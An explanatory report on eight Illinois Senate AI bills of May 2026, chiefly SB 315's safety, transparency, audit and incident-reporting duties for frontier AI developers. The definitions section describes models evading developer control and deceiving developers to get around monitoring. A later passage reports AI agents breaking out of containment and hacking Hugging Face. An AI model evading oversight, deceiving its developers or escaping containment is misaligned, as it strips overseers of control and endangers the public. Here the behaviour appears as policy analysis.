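# The eight AI bills of the Illinois Senate Democrats, May 2026

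## How the eight bills came about and how an Illinois bill becomes law

On 13 May 2026, Democrats in the Illinois Senate announced eight bills on artificial intelligence (AI). One sets safety duties for the companies that build the most powerful AI models. The others deal with chatbots, bots that buy event tickets, personal data, software that helps landlords set rents, and the use of AI and facial recognition in schools. The Senate passed all eight on 21 May. Governor JB Pritzker, also a Democrat, signed the ticket bill (SB 318) in June and the bill on AI developers (SB 315) in July. The other six stalled in the House of Representatives. The Senate, with 59 members, and the House, with 118, form the Illinois General Assembly. Democrats hold large majorities in both.

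Senator Bill Cunningham of Chicago led the news conference at the State Capitol in Springfield. He doubted that anything in American history had become "so widely used with so little regulation" (Capitol City Now, *Proposals could bring AI out of 'the wild, wild West'*, 2026). *Senate Democrats introduce bills to regulate artificial intelligence* (Schweikert, 2026) reports that the senators wanted to get their bills through both chambers by 31 May, when the spring session was due to end. The Senate's Executive Committee voted on all eight bills on the day of the news conference.

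| Bill | Sponsor | Subject | Committee result, 13 May |
|---|---|---|---|
| SB 315 | Mary Edly-Allen | Safety and transparency duties for developers of frontier (most advanced) AI models | 13–0 |
| SB 316 | Laura Ellman | Companion chatbots and users at risk of suicide | Unanimous |
| SB 317 | Rachel Ventura | Disclosure by customer service chatbots | 13–0 |
| SB 318 | Steve Stadelman | Bots that buy event tickets | 13–0 |
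| SB 340 | Laura Murphy | Consumers' control over their personal data | 9–4 |
| SB 343 | Graciela Guzmán | Software that sets rents for competing landlords | 9–4 |
| SB 415 | Karina Villa | Facial recognition and other biometric data in schools | Unanimous |
| SB 416 | Robert Martwick | AI grading and classroom use of AI | 13–0 |

The two 9–4 votes, on SB 340 and SB 343, followed party lines. The bill-tracking sites LegiScan (*IL SB0340*) and FastDemocracy (*SB 343*) list the tallies. The other six votes were unanimous, though Republicans on the committee supported SB 415 despite worrying that it would make schools less safe.

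The label "AI bills" is slightly loose. SB 340 does not refer to AI directly, but Schweikert notes that companies often use AI to analyze consumer data. Ticket bots were a problem for concertgoers well before ChatGPT was released.

### The April hearings

The package grew out of a much longer list of bills. On 9 and 10 April the Senate's subcommittee on AI and social media, which Cunningham chairs, met by video to hear testimony. The Illinois General Assembly's *Senate AI and Social Media Hearing Details* (2026) lists 47 bills for the first day, and the Assembly posted a nearly identical list for the second. The bills covered consumer protection, privacy, education and data centers, according to Capitol News Illinois.

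These were "subject matter" hearings, in which members take testimony on a topic without voting on the bills. Cunningham told the subcommittee that the aim was to listen and find the best path forward in each area (Cutinello, 2026, *Illinois Senate subcommittee holds hearing on legislation to regulate AI*). The testimony lasted nearly 11 hours. Edly-Allen presented three bills in one panel on the first day, and the software industry's trade group, BSA, sent its policy director to testify (BSA, 2026).

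Several of the eight bills have a recognizable ancestor on the April list:

- SB 315 took its name and subject from SB 3312, Edly-Allen's earlier bill, which appears in PRIA's *AI Safety Measures Act*.
- SB 316 shares its title, the Artificial Intelligence Companion Model Safety Act, with the bill in the Illinois General Assembly's *SB3384*.
- SB 318 creates the Prohibition on Bots Purchasing Tickets Act, as did the bill in the Illinois General Assembly's *SB3602*.
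- SB 343 has the same sponsor and subject as SB 1996, Guzmán's bill to prevent rental price fixing.

The origins of SB 415 go back further, to a student biometrics bill that Villa sponsored in 2025. According to the synopsis in the Illinois General Assembly's *SB1239*, that bill would have banned school districts from acquiring biometric systems to use on students, rather than only limiting their use. The Illinois General Assembly's *Senate AI and Social Media Hearing Details* (2025) lists the bill on the March 2025 agenda of Cunningham's subcommittee, but the bill went no further that spring.

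The ideas were therefore not new in May, and the Illinois Senate Democrats had some grounds for describing the package, in Cunningham's statement, as the result of "months of hearings and collaboration". But Capitol News Illinois reported that lawmakers had also negotiated behind closed doors, and the resulting texts became public only on 11 May, two days before the committee voted on them.

### A federal gap and a federal threat

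Cunningham said he acted because Congress had not. "Not much is happening at all in Washington," he told Schweikert. In December 2025, President Donald Trump signed an executive order meant to prevent a patchwork of state AI laws. The order created a federal AI Litigation Task Force to challenge such laws in court. The Center Square's *Illinois AI regulations have mild industry support, could draw federal ire* (2026) warned that new Illinois laws could draw the task force's attention.

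An executive order cannot repeal a state law. Congress can override one by statute, and a court can strike one down, but a president acting alone has to rely on lawsuits and money. The administration had threatened to withhold broadband funding from states whose AI rules it considered excessive. Cunningham responded, "We're going to do the right thing regardless of those threats." Still, some of the bills contain provisions that defer to federal action if any comes.

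The order does not seem to have slowed the states much. Six months after Trump's warning, *Trump tried to block state AI regulations* (Levy, 2026) named Illinois among the states that were increasingly regulating AI anyway. When Pritzker signed SB 315 in July, he said that Congress and the president should pass something similar but were unwilling to (Dougherty, 2026, *Pritzker signs landmark AI regulation bill that aims to mitigate risks*). He called for federal action again in November, after the midterm elections, when he proposed an agenda for the incoming Democratic Congress that included a federal framework for privacy, AI safety and data centers (CBS News, 2026, *Illinois Gov. JB Pritzker calls for federal AI regulations*).

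### The patchwork objection and the "de facto national standard"

Trump's order and the industry's testimony rested on the same complaint, that a company offering one chatbot nationwide could face fifty sets of definitions, reporting deadlines and penalties. Industry witnesses told Illinois lawmakers that such a "patchwork environment" is hard to do business in, and urged them to wait for federal action.

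The senators replied that Illinois was not adding to a patchwork of state laws, because they had modeled their bills on laws in California and New York. Cunningham said the aim was a "de facto national standard," meaning rules that companies follow everywhere because enough large states impose them, even though no federal law does. Representative Daniel Didech, who sponsored the developer-safety bill in the House, made the same case in the Chicago Sun-Times' *State lawmakers want to rein in artificial intelligence. Here's how* (2026): "We're not trying to completely recreate the wheel here."

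Cunningham said that California, New York and Illinois together would cover about 40% of the AI market in the United States. He introduced the figure with "we believe" and gave no source. The three states have roughly a fifth of the country's population and produce about a quarter of its economic output, so 40% is only right if the market is measured in a way that gives them a much larger share. Counting AI companies' revenue by where they are headquartered might produce that figure, because so many are in California, but it would be little help in judging what Illinois adds.

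The argument depends on how closely the states' texts match, not on the figure. A developer is unlikely to run one safety program for its Chicago users and another for everyone else. If California and New York already require a published safety plan, a third state that asks for much the same plan adds little cost and makes it harder for the first two to back down.

Some of the largest companies accepted this argument or had made it themselves. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, sent a representative to testify for SB 315. Ann O'Leary, vice president of global policy at OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, wrote in a statement printed by Capitol City Now that the country should ultimately have national standards, but that in their absence the Illinois bill and the laws in California and New York were helping to create "a de facto nationwide approach". Sources at the Statehouse told Capitol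 News Illinois that the industry preferred aligned state laws to a patchwork. Schweikert (2026) wrote in *Bill Regulating Powerful AI Models Advances* that lawmakers were seeking the de facto standard "at the urging of industry lobbyists".

The senators' reply is therefore strong for SB 315 but weaker for the rest of the package. SB 340, for example, follows a Minnesota privacy law, so a company that had prepared only for California's rules would have to review its practices again. Some companies also didn't want SB 315's approach. The Chicago Sun-Times reported that a handful of big technology firms opposed the House bill on safety plans.

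At a House hearing in the spring, a witness named Kahn raised a separate concern that copying other states would not address, the burden on small companies. Didech compared AI chatbots to cars, which need seat belts whether the manufacturer is the biggest in Illinois or the smallest. According to The Center Square, Kahn then clarified that core safety rules were fine, but that strict and broad liability could hurt small companies disproportionately. Their positions were closer than the exchange suggested, since Kahn was objecting to how much companies could owe when something goes wrong, not to the minimum standard Didech was defending.

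### Shell bills

Six of the eight bills have full histories on the tracking sites. Don Harmon, the president of the Senate, filed all six on 24 January 2025, long before anyone had written the AI text. News reports said that the senators had "introduced" the eight bills in May, but this was not their formal introduction.

Harmon filed shell bills. A shell bill makes a trivial change to existing law so that senators can later replace its whole text, after the deadline for filing new bills has passed. LegiScan's *IL SB0329* shows an example, a bill numbered close to the eight but not part of the package. It only "Makes a technical change in the short title Section" of the Code of Civil Procedure. Senate leaders file shell bills in bulk. The Illinois General Assembly's *Don Harmon (D)* lists a long run of consecutive bills labeled "CIVIL LAW-TECH", including SB 340. "TECH" is short for "technical",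 not "technology", even in "BUSINESS-TECH", the official label of a bill about AI companies.

The shells got most of the way through the Senate in 2025 while they were still empty. The history of SB 315 in LegiScan's *IL SB0315* is typical. The Executive Committee approved the shell 11–0 on 19 March, and it had its second reading the next day. On 11 April it went back to the Assignments Committee, which decides which Senate bills advance, and it stayed there for thirteen months.

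The Assignments Committee revived the shell on 7 May 2026, releasing it and placing it on the calendar for a final vote. Edly-Allen filed an amendment containing the real bill on 11 May and took over as chief sponsor the next day. The Executive Committee backed her amendment on 13 May.

The same dates appear in FastDemocracy's *SB 317*, FastDemocracy's *SB 416* and the histories of SB 318, SB 340 and SB 343. A list of legislation in the Illinois General Assembly's *Rachel Ventura (D)* shows that the remaining two bills, SB 316 and SB 415, also moved to the final-vote calendar on 7 May. The Illinois General Assembly's *Amendment to Senate Bill 316* replaces everything after the enacting clause, the formal opening line of every bill. So does the Illinois General Assembly's *Amendment to Senate Bill 415* (2026), which Villa filed on 11 May.

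In the 13 May 2026 votes shown in the table, the committee recommended that the full Senate adopt the new text. The bills themselves had already left committee in March 2025, when they were still empty.

The Senate Democrats used shell bills because a new bill filed in May would have missed the filing deadline and then needed three readings. The Illinois constitution requires each chamber to read a bill by title on three different days before passing it, and the shells had already had two of those readings. Using shells reduces scrutiny, since a bill can spend more than a year in the legislature while its actual contents are a few days old. The April hearings made up for some of the lost scrutiny here, at least for the ideas that witnesses had already seen in the earlier bills.

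### From committee to the governor

SB 318, the ticket bill, went through every stage between the committee and the governor's desk, and LegiScan's *IL SB0318* records each of them.

A bill that has left committee can still be changed by a floor amendment. Stadelman's first amendment to SB 318 contained the full text of the ticket bill. He filed a second on 20 May, and the Executive Committee endorsed it 11–0 the same day. Senators can amend a bill only at second reading, and SB 318 was already waiting for its third, so on 21 May they moved it back to second reading, adopted both amendments, moved it forward again and passed it 57–0. Each chamber takes its final vote at third reading, where a bill needs a majority of all members, present or not, or 30 votes in the Senate and 60 in the House. The version passed by the first chamber is called the engrossed text.

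The process then starts over in the second chamber. SB 318 reached the House the day it left the Senate, with Speaker Emanuel "Chris" Welch as its first sponsor there. Representative Nabeela Syed had taken it over by 27 May. The House has its own gatekeeper, the Rules Committee, and its own Executive Committee, which amended the bill on 28 May and approved it 12–0. The full House amended it again on 31 May and passed it 117–0.

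Because the House had amended the bill, the Senate had to vote again, a step called concurrence. The Senate agreed to the House amendments 56–0 that same day, the last of the session. The House did not amend SB 315, so that bill needed no further Senate vote. The text that both chambers have approved is called the enrolled text.

After that the legislature has 30 days to send the bill to the governor, who has 60 days to sign or veto it. If he does neither, it becomes law. Overriding a full veto takes three-fifths of the members of each chamber. The General Assembly holds a short veto session in the autumn to deal with vetoes and unfinished business (in 2026, 17–19 November and 1–3 December). The Senate sent SB 318 to Pritzker on 22 June, and he signed it on 25 June as Public Act 104-0474, effective 1 January 2027.

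### What changes after 31 May

The legislature can pass bills after 31 May, but under the constitution those bills cannot take effect before 1 June of the following year unless three-fifths of the members of each chamber vote for an earlier date. That requires 36 senators and 71 representatives, rather than the usual 30 and 60.

The difference can matter in a close vote. On 1 June 2025, one day past the deadline, the Senate voted 37–19 on House changes to an unrelated bill. The record in LegiPlex, another bill tracker, is marked "3/5 Vote Required", and the 37 votes in favor were one more than that minimum.

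Most of the AI package would have cleared the higher bar easily in the Senate, where SB 318 had 57 votes and SB 340, despite the division in committee, had 54. SB 343, the rent bill, passed 34–21, a comfortable majority but two votes short of three-fifths. SB 315, SB 318 and SB 340 all had an effective date of 1 January 2027. If any of them had missed the deadline and then fallen short of three-fifths, it would have been delayed by at least five months.

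A bill that misses the deadline can still pass. The House sent SB 340 and SB 416 back to its Rules Committee on 31 May, and from there a bill can return at any time until this General Assembly ends in January 2027. The three-fifths rule still applies in the veto session, but from 1 January a simple majority is again enough for a law to take effect at once. Illinois legislators have previously used the few days between 1 January and the end of a General Assembly.

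## What SB 315 requires of frontier AI developers

SB 315 requires AI companies to tell the state when certain things go wrong. The largest companies must also publish a plan for preventing the worst outcomes, follow it, and hire an outsider every year to check that they did. These requirements appear in the enrolled text, the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, which Pritzker signed on 6 July 2026. Companies do not need permission to train or release a model, and the act does not limit what a model may be able to do. The American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) defends this general approach, arguing that the technology changes too fast for detailed rules to keep up.

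### Which models and companies the Act covers

The Act defines a "foundation model" as one that is trained on a broad data set, designed for general output and adaptable to many different tasks. A foundation model counts as a "frontier model" if its training took more than 10^26 computing operations. Very roughly, that many operations would take 25,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips about four months. The count includes the original training run and anything the developer adds afterwards, such as fine-tuning (further training on narrower material) or reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward).

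A "frontier developer" is any person or organization outside government that trains or starts to train a frontier model. It becomes a "large frontier developer" if it and its affiliates together had more than $500 million in gross revenue in the previous calendar year. Affiliates are companies that control the developer, that it controls, or that share an owner with it. The revenue does not have to come from AI or Illinois, so a small laboratory inside a big retail group would count as large.

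Most of the Act does not mention where the developer is. Only the section on disclosure statements is limited to companies that develop, deploy or operate a frontier model at least partly in Illinois.

The enrolled text does not make clear whether a startup becomes a frontier developer by fine-tuning a frontier model that another company has released. Startups commonly download such models and fine-tune them with little computing power, but the definition also counts the original training run. On one reading, the startup is a frontier developer because the finished model exceeds the computing threshold. On the other, it is not, because it did not itself train a model "using" that much computing power.

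### Catastrophic risks and critical safety incidents

Nearly every duty depends on the term "catastrophic risk". This is a foreseeable and material risk that a developer's work with a frontier model will materially contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must also involve the model doing one of three things:

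- giving expert-level help in making or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon;
- carrying out a cyberattack, or conduct that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it, with no meaningful human oversight;
- evading the control of its developer or user.

The thresholds exclude many events that most people would call disasters. An attack that killed 40 people and hurt nobody else would fall below the casualty threshold. A fall in a company's share price, however large, does not count as property damage. The Act also excludes risks from information already publicly available in a similar form, risks from lawful federal activity, and harm involving a model and other software if the model did not materially contribute to the harm.

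A "critical safety incident" is something that has already happened. The Act lists four kinds:

- someone gains access to, alters or steals a frontier model's weights (the numbers, set in training, that determine how it responds) and death or bodily injury results;
- a catastrophic risk materializes and causes harm;
- the developer loses control of a frontier model, causing death or bodily injury;
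- a frontier model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke such behavior, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk.

Three of the four types of critical safety incident require actual harm. Theft of a model's weights, for example, would not qualify if nobody had yet been hurt, even if the model were the most capable in the world. The deception clause can apply before anyone is harmed, but only under narrow conditions.

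### Duties of every frontier developer

A frontier developer of any size must publish a transparency report on its website when it releases a new frontier model or a substantially modified one. The basic report gives the company's website, a way to contact the company, the release date, the languages the model supports, the kinds of output it produces, its intended uses and any general restrictions on use. A company can meet this requirement by including these facts in a system card, the document that AI companies usually publish with a new model.

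The report is due only when a company deploys a model, which means making it available to a third party. Sharing it mainly for research, development or evaluation doesn't count as deployment. A company therefore doesn't have to publish a report on a model it keeps for its own staff.

Frontier developers may not make materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk from their models or about how they manage that risk. Statements made in good faith that were reasonable in the circumstances are exempt.

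The whistleblower rules mainly protect "covered employees", the people whose job is to assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents. An employer may not retaliate against them, or use a contract or policy to silence them, if they have reasonable cause to believe that the company's activities pose a specific and substantial danger to the public from a catastrophic risk, or that the company has broken the Act. They can take their concerns to the state, a federal authority, a superior or a colleague with power to investigate. The employer must tell them about these rights, either through workplace notices or in writing once a year.

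SB 315 also amends the state's general Whistleblower Act to bar employers from punishing any employee for disclosing a violation of the bill in good faith.

The Act exempts covered employees' reports from public-records requests, but the exemption appears to cite the wrong section. It refers to reports "made under Section 30", which covers how the Act fits with other laws, while the whistleblower rules are in Section 20. A court would probably read the reference to mean Section 20, but an employee deciding whether to come forward might not want to rely on that.

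### What large developers must add

A large developer's central duty is to write, publish and comply with a "frontier AI framework", a document on how it manages catastrophic risks. The framework must cover ten subjects. It must explain how the company decides whether a model's abilities could pose a catastrophic risk, what it does to reduce the danger, and how it reviews those steps before releasing the model or using it extensively in-house. It must also cover security for unreleased weights, outside evaluators, the response to incidents, and internal governance. The company must also explain how it draws on national and international standards, when it updates the framework, and how it handles risks from using its models internally, including the risk that a model gets around human oversight.

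Each company chooses the content of its own framework, because the Act does not define an unacceptable level of danger or require particular tests. A company that promises to run a specific test before every release must run it, but a promise only to "consider appropriate testing" commits it to very little. This is the main weakness of the approach, and it gives cautious legal departments a reason to keep the language vague. Publication gives companies a reason to be more specific, since rivals, researchers and reporters can compare the frameworks and ask why one is less detailed than the rest.

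Each large developer must review its framework at least once a year. It may make material changes, including ones that weaken its commitments, but it must publish the new version and its reasons within 30 days of a change.

Large developers must also write longer transparency reports. These must include machine-readable summaries of the company's assessments of catastrophic risk from the model, the results, how far outside evaluators took part, and what else the company did to follow its framework.

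A large developer must send the Illinois Emergency Management Agency and Office of Homeland Security (IEMA-OHS) a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use of its models. It must do so every three months or on another reasonable schedule that it sets. The summaries are exempt from public-records requests. They give the state some information about models that a company never releases, which the transparency reports don't cover.

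A large developer must also file a disclosure statement with IEMA-OHS. Most of it is routine business information, including names, addresses and three contacts, but the ownership section is more demanding. A privately held company must list everyone who owns 5% or more of it, or has done so in the past five years. For a publicly traded company the threshold is 50%, so most would have nobody to name. Companies must renew the statement every year, and sooner if ownership of the model changes or the information changes materially. They also share the agency's costs of running the law, but the Act gives no rule for dividing those costs beyond describing each share as "pro rata".

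Finally, a large developer must give covered employees an internal channel for reporting concerns anonymously. The developer must update an employee who reports a concern each month on its investigation. It must also share the reports with its officers and directors every quarter, except with any officer or director whom the employee has accused.

### The yearly audit

The best-known part of the Act requires a large developer to hire an auditor every year, starting on 1 January 2028 or 90 days after it first qualifies as large, whichever is later. *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI*, a briefing by the law firm Latham & Watkins, describes the audit as having "no analog in California or New York law".

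The auditor checks whether the developer complied with Section 10, which contains the rules on the framework, transparency reports, internal-use summaries and misleading statements. The auditor does not have to test a model or decide whether it is safe. Incident reporting and whistleblower protection are in other sections, so they fall outside the required audit. DLA Piper's *The Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (2026) refers to "third-party audits of artificial intelligence (AI) models", but *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026) more accurately describes an audit of the developers' compliance.

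The company chooses and pays its own auditor, but it cannot make any payment depend on the result, and neither side may have a financial interest in the other. The auditor must follow generally accepted auditing standards and show that it is competent, including by having employed or contracted with people who know frontier-model safety. Illinois has no license for such auditors and no official list of them. Many people with the right expertise have worked for, or with, the handful of companies that need auditing, which could complicate audits in the first few years.

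The auditor is entitled to everything it reasonably needs, including unredacted versions of anything the company has published under the Act. To protect its secrets, the company may require the auditor to read documents on company premises and keep them confidential, or may restrict note-taking, copying and the removal of papers. These measures are common in security-sensitive work, but an auditor who cannot take notes will struggle to document a finding that the company disputes.

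The auditor then writes a report on whether the company has "substantially complied" with Section 10, explaining any material deviations and recommending improvements. The report also assesses the company's internal controls in detail, including whether the company has given named senior staff real authority to carry out its commitments. The rest of the report covers who worked on the audit, how the auditor handled conflicts of interest, what methods it used, and what kind of information it saw. The lead auditor signs the report to certify the results.

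Within 30 days of receiving the report, the company must publish a high-level summary and a redacted copy, and send the redacted copy to IEMA-OHS and the attorney general. The company does the redacting and may remove what is necessary to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to comply with other laws. It must describe what kind of material it removed and why, as far as it can without revealing the protected information. It must keep the full report for as long as a frontier model is deployed, plus five years.

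State officials have no automatic right to the full audit report. They can request access, but the Act grants it "with redactions", so the officials who enforce the law will normally read the same version as everyone else. Another provision exempts unredacted audit reports from public-records requests if the state has them, so the drafters evidently thought the state might sometimes hold one. A company could hand over its unredacted copy voluntarily, or the attorney general could seek it in a lawsuit.

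The Act sets no deadline for finishing the audit, so a company that hires its auditor late in 2028 might not publish anything until well into 2029.

### Reporting an incident

Every frontier developer, whatever its revenue, must report critical safety incidents to both IEMA-OHS and the attorney general. The report is due within 72 hours after the developer learns enough to reasonably believe that an incident has occurred.

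The report gives the date of the incident, the reasons it meets the definition, and a short, plain description. A company may amend its report if it learns more later.

If the developer discovers that the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious physical injury, it has 24 hours to alert an appropriate authority, such as the police or a public safety agency with jurisdiction. Under the text of SB 315, this warning is separate from the 72-hour report to the state, does not replace it, and may go to a different body. Illinois Senate Republicans' *New Law Establishes AI Safety and Transparency Standards* (2026) instead lists it as a faster version of the same report.

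IEMA-OHS must set up the reporting system, which the public can also use. The agency and the attorney general must review what developers submit and may review tips from the public. They may pass reports to the legislature, the governor, other state agencies or the federal government. The public cannot obtain the reports, but from 1 January 2029 the agency will publish anonymized, aggregated information about incidents once a year.

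Illinois took the definition of an incident from California, and California's experience in 2026 suggests that few events will meet it. AI agents run by OpenAI broke out of containment and hacked Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models. California concluded that the event did not meet its law's reporting threshold, according to *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026). The same event would probably be exempt in Illinois, unless it involved the kind of deception the fourth clause covers. Scott Wiener, who wrote the California law, considers the gap a mistake and has argued that Governor Gavin Newsom should have signed the broader bill he vetoed in 2024.

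### Penalties

The attorney general can sue a large developer that:

- fails to publish or send a document the Act requires;
- makes a prohibited false statement;
- skips the audit;
- fails to report an incident;
- breaks its own framework.

Penalties depend on how serious the violation was, up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one. For a company that only just qualifies as large, $1 million is 0.2% of annual revenue. The Act does not define when a continuing failure becomes a second violation, and with amounts this small, how violations are counted could matter more than the caps.

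The penalty section covers only large frontier developers. A smaller developer, such as one with revenue of $100 million, must still publish transparency reports and report incidents, but it would not face these fines for failing to do so. The section also sets no fine for retaliating against a whistleblower, whatever the company's size. An employee would have to rely on the Whistleblower Act, which already allows lawsuits over retaliation.

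IEMA-OHS, not the attorney general, handles penalties for disclosure statement violations. After giving notice and holding a hearing, the agency can impose a penalty of $1,000 for each day that a company fails to file a statement or correct false information in one. It can also collect any unpaid fees.

SB 315 creates no private right of action, so an injured person cannot sue a developer simply for violating it. But the Act does not change existing law, so someone harmed by a model could still bring an ordinary negligence claim and might use a published framework or audit report as evidence. The Act also prevents cities and counties from regulating frontier models, so Chicago cannot add stricter rules.

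### When a federal rule can count

Section 17 lets a company satisfy Illinois by following a federal rule that does the same work. IEMA-OHS must first designate the federal law, regulation or guidance document. To qualify, the rule must:

- have incident-reporting standards at least substantially equivalent to those of Illinois, although the reports need not go to Illinois;
- aim to assess, detect or mitigate catastrophic risk in substantially equivalent ways;
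- require independent audits of large developers, covering their risk assessments and incident reporting, on terms at least substantially equivalent to those of Illinois.

A company that wants to use this route declares its intent to the agency. Illinois then treats the company as compliant to the extent that it follows the federal rule. Breaking the federal rule also violates the Illinois Act, so the attorney general can still sue.

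Voluntary federal guidance would not qualify under Section 17, because the federal document has to require an audit. WilmerHale's *California Finalizes Next Wave of State AI and Privacy Regulation* (2026) notes that in September 2026 leading AI executives met Trump and endorsed a federal approach that favors industry self-regulation over government oversight. Developers could not use Section 17 under rules of that sort. Compliance with California's or New York's law does not count either, however similar the law is.

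Section 17 also does not stop Congress from overriding the state. *Toward a Federal Framework*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, describes an emerging consensus around published safety frameworks in state laws and in bills such as Michigan's. If Congress wrote that consensus into federal law but left out the audit, a company could not use Section 17 and would still have to comply with the Illinois law unless Congress had preempted it.

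### When the duties begin

SB 315 takes effect on 1 January 2027, the date in LegiScan's summary. Its two most prominent requirements start in 2028, which some news reports gave as the start date for the whole law. The enrolled text doesn't set an effective date, but under Illinois law a bill that passes before 1 June without one normally takes effect on the following 1 January.

| Date | What begins |
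|---|---|
| 1 January 2027 | Transparency reports, incident reports, the ban on misleading statements, whistleblower protection, internal-use summaries, disclosure statements and fees |
| 1 January 2028 | Published frameworks and yearly audits for large developers |
| 1 January 2029 | First annual report from IEMA-OHS |

Law firms have described the first stage of SB 315 differently. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) mentions only disclosure statements and whistleblower protection as starting in 2027, while Wilson Sonsini says most provisions start that year. The text supports Wilson Sonsini's reading, since it sets no later date for the duties to publish transparency reports and report incidents.

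Because the requirements take effect in stages, large developers must summarize risk assessments conducted under their frameworks during 2027, a year before Illinois requires them to have frameworks. This should cause little trouble, because California has required large developers to publish much the same kind of framework since January 2026.

### Three invented developers

Suppose it is the summer of 2028 and three invented companies are each releasing a new model in Illinois.

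Alder is a software company with $20 billion in revenue, but it has trained only efficient models, and its newest took 6 × 10^25 operations. Birch is a startup with $80 million in revenue. Its initial training run took 7 × 10^25 operations and reinforcement learning took another 5 × 10^25, for a total of 1.2 × 10^26. Cedar earned $200 million last year and used 4 × 10^26 operations, but it belongs to a group whose other companies earned $3 billion.

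| | Alder | Birch | Cedar |
|---|---|---|---|
| Status under the Act | Not covered | Frontier developer | Large frontier developer |
| Basic transparency report | No | Yes | Yes |
| Risk summaries in that report | No | No | Yes |
| Incident reports | No | Yes | Yes |
| Ban on misleading statements about risk | No | Yes | Yes |
| Notices to safety staff about their rights | No | Yes | Yes |
| Anonymous internal channel | No | No | Yes |
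| Published framework and yearly audit | No | No | Yes |
| Internal-use summaries | No | No | Yes |
| Disclosure statement and fees | No | No | Yes |
| Fines of up to $1 million or $3 million | No | No | Yes |

Alder has by far the most money but no duties under the Act. If it trained the same model with another 5 × 10^25 operations of reinforcement learning, the total would reach 1.1 × 10^26. Alder would immediately become a large developer, and the audit requirement would apply 90 days later. If Birch's revenue rose to $600 million in 2028, it would become a large developer on 1 January 2029 and would have to start hiring an auditor in early April.

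### The problem with counting computing power

Alder is more realistic than it looks. On 4 December 2026, Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, published an account of how the company's models have improved. Drawing on that account, Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026) reported that most of the Claude models Anthropic released in 2026 took fewer than 10^26 operations to train. Some of the models below that figure had advanced the frontier of what AI can do.

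Many of the models fall below the threshold even under the Illinois method of counting. *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026), a post on the forum LessWrong, quotes Anthropic as stating that in many cases the models used "considerably less" than 10^26. The post adds that Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, had clarified that the figure includes reinforcement learning and other later training, which SB 315 also counts.

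SB 1047, the California bill vetoed in 2024, also set a threshold of 10^26 operations. According to the Carnegie Endowment (2025), a think tank, critics of that bill warned that a fixed threshold could capture routine development while missing smaller models that reached worrying capabilities through more efficient training. By Kaplan's account, capable models were already below the threshold before the Illinois law took effect.

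Anthropic probably remains covered. A company is a frontier developer if it has trained even one frontier model. Vladimir_Nesov, a commenter on the LessWrong post, says Anthropic's statement is consistent with the possibility that its largest models, Mythos and Fable, used more than 10^26 operations. If they did, Anthropic must still write a framework, hire an auditor and file a disclosure statement.

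The larger gap is that the Act requires the framework, transparency reports and incident reports to cover only frontier models. A Claude model below the computing threshold needs none of these, even if it is more capable than a rival's model above it. The Act encourages but does not require companies to report incidents with models below the threshold. A company that trained only such models would be exempt from the whole Act, as Alder is.

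Officials would also have trouble checking how much computing a company used. The Act does not specifically require companies to report it, although IEMA-OHS could ask for it in the disclosure statement. Outsiders can only estimate it, and their estimates can change considerably. Vladimir_Nesov guessed that Anthropic's Opus 4 models began with about 3 × 10^26 operations, then cut the estimate substantially after Anthropic's statement.

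Vladimir_Nesov argued in the same thread that even with recent gains in efficiency, training a model to match the first version of Fable would take about 10^26 operations, and matching a newer version would take more. If that is right, the threshold will cover the most powerful models for a while. It will become less useful as training becomes more efficient.

No replacement is obviously better. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed that companies set shared limits on AI development using "pretraining loss", which measures how well a model predicts text after its first stage of training. Because loss measures the result of training and not the effort behind it, a more efficient company could not avoid a limit so easily. But Kaplan (2026), responding to the proposal in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, points out that loss does not reflect reinforcement learning,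 the stage in which models learn to write code and solve science problems. A law based on loss alone would miss those improvements. A revenue test would be easier to apply, but it would exempt a small company with a dangerous model.

The more practical remedy is to revise the number regularly. California's law requires the state's Department of Technology to recommend changes to the definitions every year, starting by 1 January 2027. Illinois has a weaker provision. IEMA-OHS may recommend updates in its annual report, which is first due two years later. In both states, the legislature would still have to change the law.

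### California and New York

SB 315 follows two earlier laws, California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) and New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act. DLA Piper found the three very similar in scope and substance, apart from Illinois's audit requirement. New York's legislature amended the RAISE Act in 2026 to bring it closer to California's law.

| | California (SB 53) | New York (RAISE Act, as amended) | Illinois (SB 315) |
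|---|---|---|---|
| In force from | 1 January 2026 | 1 January 2027 | 1 January 2027, with framework and audit from 2028 |
| Computing threshold | More than 10^26 operations | More than 10^26 operations | More than 10^26 operations |
| Revenue threshold for large developers | More than $500 million | More than $500 million | More than $500 million |
| Normal deadline for incident reports | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours |
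| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million | $1 million, then $3 million |
| Yearly independent audit | Not required | Not required | Required from 2028 |

Because Illinois, New York and California use the same thresholds, a company can work out once whether all three laws apply. But all three laws can miss models trained efficiently enough to fall below those thresholds. Illinois followed New York in requiring companies to report incidents within three days, so a company covered by both laws gains little from California's 15-day deadline.

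Section 17 changes another provision borrowed from California, which lets companies rely on an equivalent federal rule only for incident reporting. Illinois allows this for the whole Act, but only if federal rules require audits.

The audit could extend the senators' "de facto national standard." The framework an auditor examines for Illinois will usually be the same document the company published for California, and anyone can read the published version of the audit report.

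In 2026 California enacted AB 1405 and SB 813, which focus on AI auditors. According to WilmerHale, these laws give California a state-recognized framework for AI auditing, as Connecticut and Virginia have. California's registry of auditors must be fully running by 1 January 2029, but the laws do not yet require any model to be audited, according to de Boer's *California Just Passed Two Major AI Laws*. Illinois, by contrast, requires audits from 2028 but has no system for approving auditors. If California's registry works, Illinois companies might choose auditors from it.

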